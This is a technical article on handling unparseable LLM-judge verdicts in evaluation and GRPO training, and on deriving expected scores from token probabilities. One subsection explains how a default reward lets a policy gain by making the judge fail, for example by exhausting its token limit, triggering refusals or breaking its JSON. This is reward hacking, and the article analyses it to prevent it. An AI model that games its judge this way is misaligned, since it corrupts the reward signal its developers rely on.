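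Rejecting an out-of-range number is safer than clipping it, because it can mean several things. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 12 may be a slip, while an 85 suggests that the judge is scoring out of 100. Clipping moves a number to the nearest end of the scale, so both would become 10, as would a poor score of 30 out of 100.

Scores inside the range but between the permitted levels do less harm. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored feedback from AI coaches to dental hygiene students. Six of the seven criteria allowed only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but one judge, Qwen3.8-27B, put 8.0% of its scores between these levels. Rounding to the nearest level changed no judge's average on any criterion by more than 0.015.

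A judgement can also pass every format check and still be useless. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, found that some judges returned valid JSON with empty fields. Code that substitutes 0 for an empty field would hide this failure.

It also matters whether the evaluated model or the judge failed. *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit Inspect, uses `invalid_response_format` when the evaluated model doesn't follow the requested format, `no_response` when it writes nothing, and `grader_failed` when the judge provides no usable verdict. An empty response deserves a low score, but an unreadable verdict is weak evidence about the response, which may be excellent.

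### How toolkits treat an unreadable verdict

When Inspect can't read the verdict of a built-in judge, it records the value NaN ("not a number"), saves the judge's text, and leaves the response out of the average. It records errors during scoring, such as a failed call, separately, and by default the first error stops the whole run. The count of unscored responses can understate the number of unreadable verdicts. If Inspect runs a question twice and can read only one of the two verdicts, its default average uses that one and counts the question as scored.

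NeMo Gym writes failed calls to a separate file, excludes them from the metrics, and lets the user retry them later. But if a judgement arrives and the parser can't read it, NVIDIA considers this a legitimate wrong answer. Each benchmark has its own rule for empty judgements, so two benchmarks in the same toolkit may treat them differently.

UK AISI gives an example with four responses. The judge accepts one and rejects one, scoring fails with an error on the third, and the verdict on the fourth is unreadable. If the error is a failed call and the run continues, the reported accuracy depends on the rule:

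| Rule | Failed call | Unreadable verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Left out | Left out | 1/2 |
| NeMo Gym | Left out | Wrong answer | 1/3 |
| Zero for every failure | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | 1/4 |

OpenAI's *Graders*, which covers a service that the company is phasing out, describes a default score of 0 for judge output that isn't numeric. OpenAI clips numbers outside the allowed range to its nearest end. The interface for testing a grader also returns separate flags for a judge's parse error, refusal and server error. A developer who saves these flags can distinguish a failure from a 0 that the judge gave.

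Zero is also the default in some training runs. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using GPT-OSS-20B as a judge that scored each response against 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A response got a reward of 0 if its judgement was invalid, a choice they call conservative. This prevents a response from getting credit without a score, but the 0 also lowers the group's mean and can leave mediocre responses above it. They report that zero rewards became steadily rarer during training. The policy may have written fewer worthless responses, or the judge may have produced fewer invalid judgements. We can't tell which from the rewards, because both cases get 0.

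Open-R1, an open-source training project, once did the opposite for a related problem. The code in Lynnzake's bug report *Fail to parse gold solution* (2025) gives a reward of 1.0 when the reference answer to a mathematics problem is unreadable, with a comment that this skips the example. That is roughly true with GRPO, because all responses to a prompt share one reference answer, so they all get 1.0 and their advantages are zero. But the average reward still includes these rewards, and agulati18 objected in *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…* that they artificially inflate the reported metric.

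The similar function in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* returns no value in this case, which tells the trainer to skip the example. Mintlify documents a variant for models that reason before answering. It also separates the two causes, giving 0 to a response without the marker that ends the reasoning and no value when the reference answer is unreadable. A judge's failure is harder to handle because it usually affects only one response in the group. A reward of 1.0 for that response would make it the best or joint best.

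### How often judges fail

In Temkit's *AMEL* (2026), twelve models answered yes/no questions about code, forum comments and meals. The parser found no verdict in 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.09%). Two of the models produced 68% of these failures, so the average rate is not typical of most models. The table compares some of Temkit's rates with those of DeShong and colleagues and Katzy and colleagues.

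| Study | Judge | Share without a readable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Temkit | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.05% |
| DeShong and colleagues | Granite-4.2-30B | 0.1% |
| DeShong and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6% |
| DeShong and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | 1.6% |
| Katzy and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Over 20% |
| Temkit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.3% |
| Temkit | Qwen3 30B | 28.4% |

These results show that a capable model isn't necessarily easy to parse, though the prompts and formats differ too much to rank the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B often wrote conditional replies such as "This depends on ...", which may be fair for a borderline item but can't be read by a yes/no parser. Allowing a third answer, such as "uncertain", would let the parser record many of these judgements.

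Bhattarai and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b as their judge, but with a different task and prompt, so the failure rate of over 20% may not apply to their run. It is still a good reason to count parse failures separately from genuine zeros.

Failure rates also rise when one reward needs several scores. Gemma-4-31B failed on 1.6% of individual scores in the dental study, but 10.4% of responses lacked at least one of the seven scores. If the reward requires all seven and failures are independent across responses, about 59% of GRPO groups of eight would contain at least one incomplete reward.

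### Why failures are not random

If parsing failures were random, leaving them out would only make the sample smaller. Temkit tested whether they were random in a study of how earlier verdicts in a conversation influence the next one. The models judged each item either alone or after a series of mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed verdicts. The parser failed on 9.71% of replies to items shown alone, and on 6.29% to 7.38% in the other three conditions.

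A chi-squared test measures how far such counts are from what a single shared failure rate would produce. With four conditions, chance alone would give a value above 7.8 less than 5% of the time, and Temkit obtained 96.58. The study found a difference between the items shown alone and the rest, and the items shown alone had lost the most replies.

Temkit tested how much the missing verdicts could matter by filling them in two extreme ways. The original effect was d = −0.17, where d is the average shift in verdicts divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. Filling every gap with the answer that would shrink the effect most gave −0.025, and filling every gap with the answer that would enlarge it most gave −0.32. The effect stayed negative, but its largest possible size was about thirteen times its smallest. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since every missing verdict would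 have to point the same way.

The same method works for an average score. If a share m of the scores is missing, the readable scores average x, and the scale runs from a to b, the complete average must lie between these limits:

lower limit = (1 − m)x + ma

upper limit = (1 − m)x + mb

If 5% of a model's scores are missing and the readable ones average 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over all scores lies between 0.665 and 0.715. For a second model with 5% missing and a readable average of 0.67, the range is 0.637 to 0.687. The ranges overlap, so the missing scores alone could reverse the order of the two models.

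A default verdict doesn't solve this, as Temkit's first parser shows. Its fallback rules looked for "no" before "yes", so mixed and hedged replies became "no". When the parser was revised to treat the two answers equally, 1,643 replies changed from "no" to "yes" and 366 from "no" to no verdict. The measured effect on the same 75,898 replies grew from −0.14 to −0.17.

In the dental study, Gemma's failures were most common on longer prompts. Correctness and completeness, the only two criteria for which the judge also read a reference response, accounted for 107 of its 137 missing scores. Bad responses may also have caused more failures. Thirty-five responses had hit their token limit, and nearly all of them contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the real feedback. Gemma gave no correctness score for three of the 35 (8.6%) and no completeness score for five (14.3%), compared with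 4.8% and 4.2% over all 1,200 responses. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, leaving out the failures removes some of the worst responses and inflates the average score of the model that wrote them.

DeShong and colleagues ran their three local judges at temperature 0, so the judges always chose the most probable token. Retrying the failed items unchanged produced the same failures. For their later comparisons, they used only responses that all five judges had scored on the relevant criterion. They note that the results therefore describe only those responses.

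Language can affect parsing even more than prompt length does. Katzy and colleagues had eight judges assess code comments in five languages, and traced parse failures to malformed JSON, endless repetition that ran into the token limit, and refusals that broke the format. Qwen3-VL-235B's output was almost perfectly parseable in most settings. But when prompted to reason step by step, the model often failed to give parseable output in Greek, and it returned empty JSON for more than 60% of Polish and 80% of Dutch items. An average over all languages and prompts would hide that the judge was effectively unusable in Polish and Dutch with that prompt.

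### One missing score in a GRPO group

Take the group from the introduction, with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and suppose that the last judgement is unreadable. Its true score is 0.8, but the trainer doesn't know that. The table gives the advantages under several rules:

| Rule for the missing score | Response 1 (0.8) | Response 2 (0.6) | Response 3 (0.4) | Response 4 (unreadable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
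| True score, for comparison | 0.78 | −0.26 | −1.31 | 0.78 |
| Set it to 0 | 1.02 | 0.44 | −0.15 | −1.32 |
| Leave the response out | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | No update |
| Set it to 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.15 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Set it to the mean of the others, 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.00 | −1.22 | 0.00 |

In the introduction's example, giving response 4 a score of 0 penalizes it even though it is one of the two best responses, and turns response 2's small penalty into a reward. A score of 0.5 has the same two effects. Leaving response 4 out gives no response a false reward or penalty, although response 2 no longer receives its small penalty.

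Using the mean of the other scores is not quite equivalent, because adding a score at the mean reduces the group's standard deviation and scales up the remaining advantages by about 22%. In a group of 32, the same error would be under 2%.

Leaving out responses that have no readable score also has limits. If only one score in a group is readable, there is nothing to compare it with, and two scores show only which response scored higher. The code must also exclude missing scores before it computes the mean. Inspect uses NaN to keep a missing score from distorting an average, but in ordinary arithmetic the mean of any list that contains NaN is NaN, which can make every advantage in the group NaN.

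Large groups often contain at least one judgement with no readable score. If 1% of judgements fail independently, this happens in 27.5% of groups of 32, compared with the 7.7% calculated earlier for groups of eight.

### How a default score can reward unreadable judgements

A fixed default can also give the policy a reason to make judgements unreadable. Let s be the score a response would get from a readable judgement, d the default score, and p the probability that the judgement is unreadable. Then:

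expected reward = (1 − p)s + pd = s + p(d − s)

If the default reward d is greater than the score s that a response would otherwise get, the expected reward rises with p, the probability that no score can be read. The policy then gains from any feature of its responses that makes the judge fail to give a readable score more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, a default of 0 prevents this, while a default of 0.5 lets any response that would score below 0.5 gain. A default of 0 has the same flaw on a scale from −1 to 1, where responses that would score below 0 can gain.

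Suppose four poor responses deserve −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8 on that scale. Their advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. If the judgement of the last one is unreadable and the code records 0, the advantages become 0.39, −0.39, −1.16 and 1.16, so the update encourages the worst response most.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a reward function that gives wrong answers between −1.0 and −0.5 and correct ones between 0.5 and 1.0. On this scale, a default of 0 when no score can be read would be higher than the reward for any wrong answer. The function avoids this problem because a program checks the answers instead of a judge, and the function returns no value when the reference answer is unreadable.

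The settings in OpenAI's guide could, however, give non-numeric output a higher score than a deliberate penalty. The guide suggests that a prompt might tell the judge to return −1.0 if the inputs don't meet some condition. With the default range of 0 to 1, that score is clipped to 0. If a developer extends the range to −1 to keep the penalty, non-numeric output still becomes 0.

As with other reward hacking, this can happen without intent. Training would reinforce any response that happened to be long enough to use up the judge's token limit, contain material the judge refuses to discuss, or include quotation marks that break the judge's JSON. This is a deduction from the reward rule, not a documented case.

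Leaving a response out provides no such gain, since the policy isn't updated on it. But a bad response that is left out also doesn't get the negative advantage it should have, so training doesn't discourage the policy from writing responses that keep the judge from giving a readable score.

A default at the bottom of the scale supplies that pressure, but it can also discourage good responses. If the judge refuses to discuss overdoses, a careful medical answer gets the same reward as a dangerous one. If the judge fails more often in Greek, the policy may learn to answer Greek questions in English. A default below the scale makes this worse. With −1 for the missing score in the group above, the other three advantages would be 0.73, 0.49 and 0.24, so even the response with the lowest readable score would be reinforced.

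### Choosing a rule for evaluation

In an evaluation, no model learns from the individual scores, so the aim is an accurate estimate. A score that is still missing after a retry should normally stay missing. The results should then include the number of missing scores for each judge and each evaluated model, and the limits calculated above. If a difference between two models could disappear within those limits, someone should read the cases with missing scores before drawing a conclusion.

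Retrying a failed call to the judge is harmless as long as the response being judged stays the same. Inspect's option for retrying after an error can rerun the whole item, including the evaluated model's response. If some responses cause scoring errors, the retries replace them until one can be scored, and the final sample contains too few of the responses that are hard to score.

Retrying an unreadable verdict needs more care. At temperature 0, the retry has to change something, such as the token limit or the format instruction, or it will probably produce the same output. At a higher temperature, a new sample may be readable, but the score then comes only from runs in which the judge gave a clear verdict. If a judge outputs nine hedged answers and one "yes", recording only the "yes" hides its lack of confidence. Limiting the number of retries and recording how many each score needed at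 least makes such cases visible.

Failures of the evaluated model are different, because leaving them out can produce very misleading scores. On one task in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the code could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the official calculation ignored unreadable answers, so the model scored 100.0%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gave 0.2%. Neither score reflected what the model knew, since it scored 70.9% with standardised prompts, settings and answer extraction. Above a failure rate of a few percent, fixing the format and the parser is therefore more useful than debating whether to count unreadable answers.

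### Choosing a rule for training

In training, every substitute score changes the policy, and nobody reads most judgements. The works above don't compare the rules in otherwise identical training runs, so the choice of rule depends on the arithmetic and the cause of the failures.

Retrying is the best first step because it can recover the true score and takes little extra compute. Bhattarai and colleagues needed 2,048 judgements per training step, so at a 1% failure rate, retrying each failure once would add about 20. The retry should send the same response to the same judge, with a higher token limit if the judgement was truncated. If the judgement was unreadable, the retry can use constrained decoding for the last line or pass the judgement to a second model, as described in the previous section.

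If the retry fails, the trainer should leave the response out and compute the advantages from the rest of the group. It should skip the group if fewer than two scores remain. A reasonable stricter rule is to require scores for at least half the group.

A penalty makes sense when the response is at fault and a simple check can confirm it. For example, the developer can decide before training that empty responses and those over a fixed length get the lowest score. The code can apply this rule before it calls the judge, so the score doesn't depend on whether the judgement is readable. This also removes the easiest way for the policy to make the judge fail.

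Bhattarai and colleagues use a simpler rule, which scores every parse failure as 0. This is defensible on a scale that starts at 0, provided failures are rare. It never rewards an unreadable judgement and needs no extra code. However, it penalizes good responses most, since a response worth 0.9 loses 0.9 when the judgement can't be parsed, while one worth 0.1 loses only 0.1.

Whichever rule applies, the log should contain the cause of each failure, the complete judgement, and the length and language of the response. A failure rate that jumps from one training step to the next suggests a problem with the judge or the server. If it climbs gradually while the judge and prompts stay the same, the policy's responses are probably causing it. Scoring a sample of the excluded responses by hand or with another judge would then show whether the policy is avoiding penalties for bad responses or losing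 credit for good ones.

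## Reading the score from token probabilities

Even a perfect parser returns only the score the judge wrote. The token probabilities also show whether a 7 was almost certain or only slightly more likely than an 8. If the software that runs the judge provides these probabilities, the reward code can use all of them instead of only the written score.

### The expected score

The usual method is to average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

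E[s] = Σ s · P(s)

The expected score is the sum of s × P(s) over the valid scores, for example 1 to 10. P(s) is the probability the judge gave to score s, divided by the total probability of all valid scores. The division corrects for probability that goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as an asterisk. If the judge gives 0.3 to 7, 0.2 to 8 and 0.5 to other tokens, the sum without the division is 3.7, even though 7 and 8 were the only scores given any probability. With the division, the expected score is 7.4.

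Two responses can have the same mode score but very different expected scores:

| Response | Probabilities | Mode score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 8 | 7 | 7.4 |
| B | 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 4 | 7 | 5.8 |

Greedy decoding gives both A and B a 7, so a trainer that uses the written score treats them as equally good. Their expected scores differ by 1.6 points because the judge's second most likely score was higher than 7 for A and much lower than 7 for B.

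Two early methods that used this average were G-Eval (2023), which scores generated text with GPT-4, and RLAIF, which trains a model on feedback from another model. According to Wang, Zhang and Choi, the G-Eval and RLAIF papers described benefits of the mean but didn't compare it with the mode. Later work found the mean better for scoring summaries and dialogues.

### Mode against mean

Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a much broader comparison with four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for evaluation. They used 2,985 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human votes were unanimous. A method earned one point for preferring the right response and half a point for a tie.

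The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These covered the four judges, three ways of judging (scoring one response, scoring two together, and picking a winner), prompts with and without written reasoning, and five test sets. The table shows the accuracy of pointwise judging on RewardBench, in percent:

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
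|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties. Without reasoning, Llama's mode scores were tied for 35% of the pairs, and the mean favored the right response in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half a point, breaking these ties accounts for about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points, of Llama's 7.1-point gain. For GPT-4o, the same calculation with 17% ties and 72% accuracy gives 3.7 of the 4.0 points. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean is therefore most useful for separating responses that the mode scores equally.

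A finer scale doesn't make the mode more accurate. When the judges scored from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but its accuracy stayed at about 72%. GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, and its accuracy dropped to 81.7%. Rounding the mean to a whole number on the 99-point scale was more accurate, at 86.5% for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama. A developer who needs whole-number scores can use this method.

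Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried risk-averse scores, which penalize a response if the judge gives a substantial probability to a low score. One version subtracts the lower semi-deviation, a measure of spread that counts only scores below the mean:

risk-averse score = E[s] − √( Σ P(s) · max(E[s] − s, 0)² )

For the two responses above, it lowers A from 7.4 to 7.1 and B from 5.8 to 4.7. Without reasoning, accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama, and Llama's accuracy on MT-Bench fell by 0.1 points. Used as a reward, such a score would also penalize good responses that are hard for the judge to assess, so the plain mean is a better starting point.

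Probabilities also help in pairwise judging, particularly when the two orders give different winners. If the judge prefers A with a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two labels produce a tie. Averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gives 0.65, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that could also declare ties, averaging the probabilities first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

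### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

All four judges in the table were more accurate without reasoning when the score was the mean, by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When the score was the mode, leaving out the reasoning added an average of only 1.4 points.

The likely cause is that the judge commits to an answer in its reasoning, before it reaches the score. Suppose a judge is unsure whether a response contains a factual error. If it scores immediately, the score probabilities reflect both possibilities. Once it has written "the second paragraph contains an error", the score has to fit that sentence, and the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier doubt. On RewardBench, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on a 9-point scale was 0.82 points without reasoning and 0.31 with it. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

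However, the smaller judges often needed reasoning to pick a winner directly. Without it, Prometheus-2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. The study used only one reasoning prompt per setting, which asked for a short explanation, and its judges date from 2024 or earlier, so models that reason at length before every reply may behave differently.

More recent results suggest that the narrowing can be extreme. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three judges that assess responses about images. All three wrote an analysis and then a score from 1 to 5. The most probable score had a probability above 0.99 in 25.6% of judgements by LLaVA-Critic-7B, 43.0% by the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, and 83.0% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probability is that high, the expected score is within 0.04 points of the most probable score.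 Gemini's near-certainty was hardly justified, since its score matched the human rating exactly in only 32.1% of cases.

Such small differences still break ties, and GRPO can scale them up to full-sized advantages when all other scores in the group are equal. It is therefore worth using labelled examples to check, before training, whether the differences contain useful information.

### Finding the score token

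For a judge that reasons first, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a scale on which the judge's tokeniser stores every score as one token.
2. Ask the judge to finish with a fixed label and the score, such as "Score: 7".
3. Find the score token in the output and read the probabilities for that position.
4. Add together the probabilities of tokens that mean the same score, such as "7" with and without a leading space.
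5. Check the total probability of the valid scores, then rescale it to 1 and compute the expected score.
6. Save the expected score together with the score in the text.

The third step is the hardest because the reasoning may contain many other digits. Kumar and colleagues' code searches in three stages. It first looks for "Score:" and takes the next digit from 1 to 5, which worked for at least 95% of outputs from LLaVA-Critic and Gemini. If the label is missing, it looks for a digit shortly after the word "score" or "rating". If that also fails, it takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the output, as it did for about 1% of Phi-4's judgements. This last stage has the same weakness as the catch-all step in a parser cascade. A manual check of 100 outputs per judge found no errors, but each judge's true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

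Wang, Zhang and Choi used the requested format to locate the score if there was one. Otherwise, they took the last position where the probabilities of the valid scores summed to more than 0.5. If no position qualified, they recorded the lowest score, 1.

With an open-weight model, the code can also be off by one position. The model's output at each position contains the probabilities for the next token, so the probabilities for the score are one position before the score. Code that reads them at the score's own position gets the probabilities for whatever follows, such as a comma. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a regular expression to find the digit in the text, map its character position to a token, and go back one position.

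Saving both scores makes these errors easy to detect. With greedy decoding, the score in the text must be the most probable valid score at that position. If the two differ, the code is probably reading the wrong position or splitting a numeral. With sampling, the two can differ without an error.

The total probability in step 5 matters because rescaling can hide a judge's failure to give a score, as constrained decoding did in the earlier example of an empty response. The valid scores in that example had a total probability of only 0.4, so treating any total below 0.5 as a missing score would catch the failure.

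### Missing probabilities

Some providers return no token probabilities, and others return them only for the most probable tokens. Kumar and colleagues got the top 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a score from 1 to 5 wasn't among those tokens, they assigned it a probability of 0.00001. This affected fewer than 0.5% of Gemini's judgements, and using other small values instead made no measurable difference to their results.

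On a 100-point scale, a list of 20 tokens leaves out at least 80 scores. Suppose the listed scores have a total probability of 0.9 and an average of 70 after rescaling. If the other 0.1 belongs to unlisted scores from 1 to 100, the true expected score lies between 63.1 and 73. The actual range is narrower, because no unlisted score can be more probable than the least probable token on the list. A scale with 5 or 9 points largely avoids the problem.

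### Numerals split over several tokens

A score that takes up more than one token can give a wrong result without raising an error. Some tokenisers store every number up to 999 as a single token, while others split numbers into digits. With the second kind, both 1 and 10 begin with the token "1". Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.3 to "1", 0.2 to "8" and 0.5 to "9", and would always follow the "1" with a "0". Code that uses only the first token computes an expected score of 6.4, when the correct value is 9.1. This gap grows with the probability of a 10.

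Reading only the first digit changes almost every score on a scale from 0 to 100. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a judge to rate answers on this scale for alignment and coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment was below 30 and its coherence was at least 50. A pipeline that applied the same rule but read only the first digit would turn a coherence of 85 into 8. No score could be above 9, so every answer would fail the coherence check and the pipeline would report a misalignment rate of 0%, which could easily be mistaken for a good result.

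The exact solution is to multiply token probabilities, so the probability of 85 is the probability of "8" times the probability of "5" after "8". However, the judge's output includes second-digit probabilities only for the first digit it wrote. Getting them for other first digits requires extra calls, up to one for each possible digit. Ji and colleagues point out that decimals have the same problem, because the probability of "3" is little help in predicting whether the judge would continue to 3.1 or 3.9.

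Reading the whole number from the text, with constrained decoding if necessary, gives the right score but discards the distribution. The written scores may also be coarser than the scale suggests. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the share of answers below 30 mostly reflected how often it wrote one particular number. A 9-point scale with one digit per score is simpler, and the expected score can still fall between whole numbers.

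### TrustJudge and the case against discrete scores

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) argues that discrete scores cause judges to contradict themselves. For example, a judge might give two responses a 4 each but prefer one in a direct comparison. The method asks the judge for scores on a finer scale, usually 100 points instead of 5, computes the expected score, and converts it back to the original scale.

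They prove that two score distributions can have the same discrete score but different expected scores, as with responses A and B above. The proof shows only that such cases exist. Expected scores also lose information, because a distribution with all its probability on 6 and one split evenly between 5 and 7 both have an expected score of 6.

Their main measure, shown in the table as a percentage, is the share of response pairs for which the two scores disagree with the direct comparison. The G-Eval column shows their version of G-Eval, which adds up the weighted scores without rescaling the probabilities.

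| Judge | Written score | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.75 | 53.63 | 49.28 |

For the first three judges, most of the improvement comes from using probabilities at all. Part of it also comes from how contradictions are counted. Equal scores count as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these cases. The gain also depends on the task. In a separate test with three small judges, TrustJudge produced slightly more contradictions than written scores on mathematics (19.55% against 19.41%).

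The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contradicted itself far more often than the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics may have damaged its ability to judge. The expected score still helped, so written reasoning doesn't necessarily make the probabilities useless.

For pairwise judging, TrustJudge presents the two responses in both orders, adds up each result's probabilities, and chooses the result with the highest total. This reduced contradictions such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of four-response sets with such a contradiction fell from 11.70% to 2.83%.

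The formula printed in the paper distorts the expected score because it applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, to values that are already probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4, so the expected score is 3.38. The printed formula gives 3.07, because it also assigns substantial weight to 1, 2 and 5. On a 100-point scale, a score of 90 given with probability 1 would become 51.2, and a score of 10 would become 49.8. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, and if these are the logarithms of the probabilities, softmax gives the correct result.

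There is also some evidence from training. Wang, Song and colleagues used judges' scores to select preferred and rejected responses for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B won 24.16% of comparisons when trained using expected scores on a 100-point scale, compared with 20.93% using written scores on a 5-point scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 18.76% and 15.09%. The scale and the scoring method changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment also used DPO rather than GRPO, in which the size of each score has a more direct effect.

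### Training a judge on its expected score

The judges in Wang, Zhang and Choi's comparison were not specifically trained to make their score probabilities meaningful. Expected Value Alignment, developed by Ji and colleagues, adds this training. Their judge, Leibniz, assesses reasoning steps for proofs in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It writes a critique, then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for logic, relevance to the current proof, and clarity.

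The digits "1" to "5" are the anchor tokens. The code ignores every other token, rescales the probabilities of these five, and computes the expected score. During training, human experts supply decimal scores. If an expert gives 3.8, Leibniz learns to write a 4, while a second term in the training loss moves the expected score towards 3.8:

loss = text loss + 0.5 × average of (E[s] − expert's score)²

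Averaging the three scores preserves differences that rounding would remove. For example, 3.6 and 4.4 both round to 4.

On 400 test examples, Leibniz ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one 84.6% of the time. A model trained only to write the critique and rounded scores reached 78.5%, and one with an added output layer that predicted a number directly reached 81.2%. The direct predictor had a slightly lower squared error on the logic score, 0.312 against 0.334 for Leibniz. Leibniz differed from the text-only model both in its training loss and because the code read its score from token probabilities. Computing the text-only model's expected score from its own token probabilities would have shown how much the extra loss contributed.

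Leibniz learns from critiques that people wrote. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead, so the judge can try out its own reasoning. A common reward for training a judge is 1 for the exact human score and 0 for anything else. If the human score is 5, a judge that gives a 4 gets no more reward than one that gives a 1. *REAL* gives a higher reward when the squared error between the judge's expected score and the human score is smaller, and adds a term for the probability the judge assigns to the human score.

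Suppose the human score is 5, and the judge writes two different lines of reasoning. After the first, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 5 and 0.5 to a score of 4, so its expected score is 4.5 and its squared error is 0.25. After the second, it assigns 0.5 to a score of 5 and 0.5 to a score of 1, so its expected score is 3 and its squared error is 4. Both would receive the same average reward under exact match, but *REAL* favours the first. A separate part of the update adjusts the score probabilities directly.

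Zhang and colleagues report that this raised Qwen3-32B's average Pearson correlation with the target scores by 8.40 points compared with the same model after supervised training, and by 18.30 points compared with the original model. Their formula sums over the single digits 0 to 9, so a scale that includes 10 would need a different version. It also leaves out the rescaling step, an omission that makes little difference only if nearly all of the probability is on digits.

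### Using more than the expected score

An expected score reduces the distribution to one number, so keeping the whole distribution might help. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining six small judges. A small trained model sets each judge's weight for each response. The code then combines the judges' distributions with a weighted geometric mean and computes the expected score only at the end.

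This favours scores that all judges consider possible. Suppose one judge is evenly split between 2 and 4, and another between 4 and 5. Their expected scores are 3 and 4.5, which average 3.75. With equal weights, combining the distributions first gives 4, the only score that both judges give any probability.

*JudgeMoE* found that expected scores usually agreed better with human rankings than written scores did. Each of five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of dataset and judge, so a developer has to test the scale on the task at hand.

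The benefit of the more complex method is less certain. On the original ten test conditions, *JudgeMoE* reached an average rank correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and the 95% interval for the difference between this and *JudgeMoE* ran from −0.007 to 0.088. This comparison is demanding because nobody would know the best judge for each condition in advance. With six more conditions, the average gain over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant, but some conditions shared examples.

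Liu and colleagues also gave the weighting model summaries of each distribution, such as its entropy (a measure of how spread out it is). The summaries added less than the probabilities, which already contained most of the useful information. For a pipeline with one judge, it is therefore sensible to start with the expected score and use a more complex method only if it performs better on labelled examples.

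### Repeated sampling without probabilities

If a provider doesn't return probabilities, the developer can run the judge several times and average the written scores. At a temperature of 1, this estimates the same expected score, but with sampling error. Individual scores for response B have a standard deviation of 1.47, so the standard error is 0.73 after four runs and 0.37 after sixteen. When the judge doesn't reason first, one call with probabilities gives the expected score exactly.

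Temperature also changes the result. At 0.7, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.64 and 0.36, which raises response B's expected score from 5.8 to 5.9. At a temperature of 0, every run should return 7, so repeating the judgement adds almost no information.

When the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, repeated sampling can work better than reading token probabilities from a single run. Suppose the judge identifies an error in response B in 40% of runs and then puts nearly all the probability on a score of 4. In the other 60%, it misses the error and puts nearly all the probability on 7. The expected score from one run is therefore close to either 4 or 7, depending on the reasoning, and estimating the overall average of 5.8 takes several runs.

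The two methods can be combined by computing the expected score in each run and averaging the results, which removes the part of the sampling error that comes from choosing the final token. Ji and colleagues mention this option but use greedy decoding, because at a temperature of 0.7 the critique sometimes changed and affected the score. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test averages over several reasoned judgements either, so we can't tell from their results whether such averages would beat a single score without reasoning.

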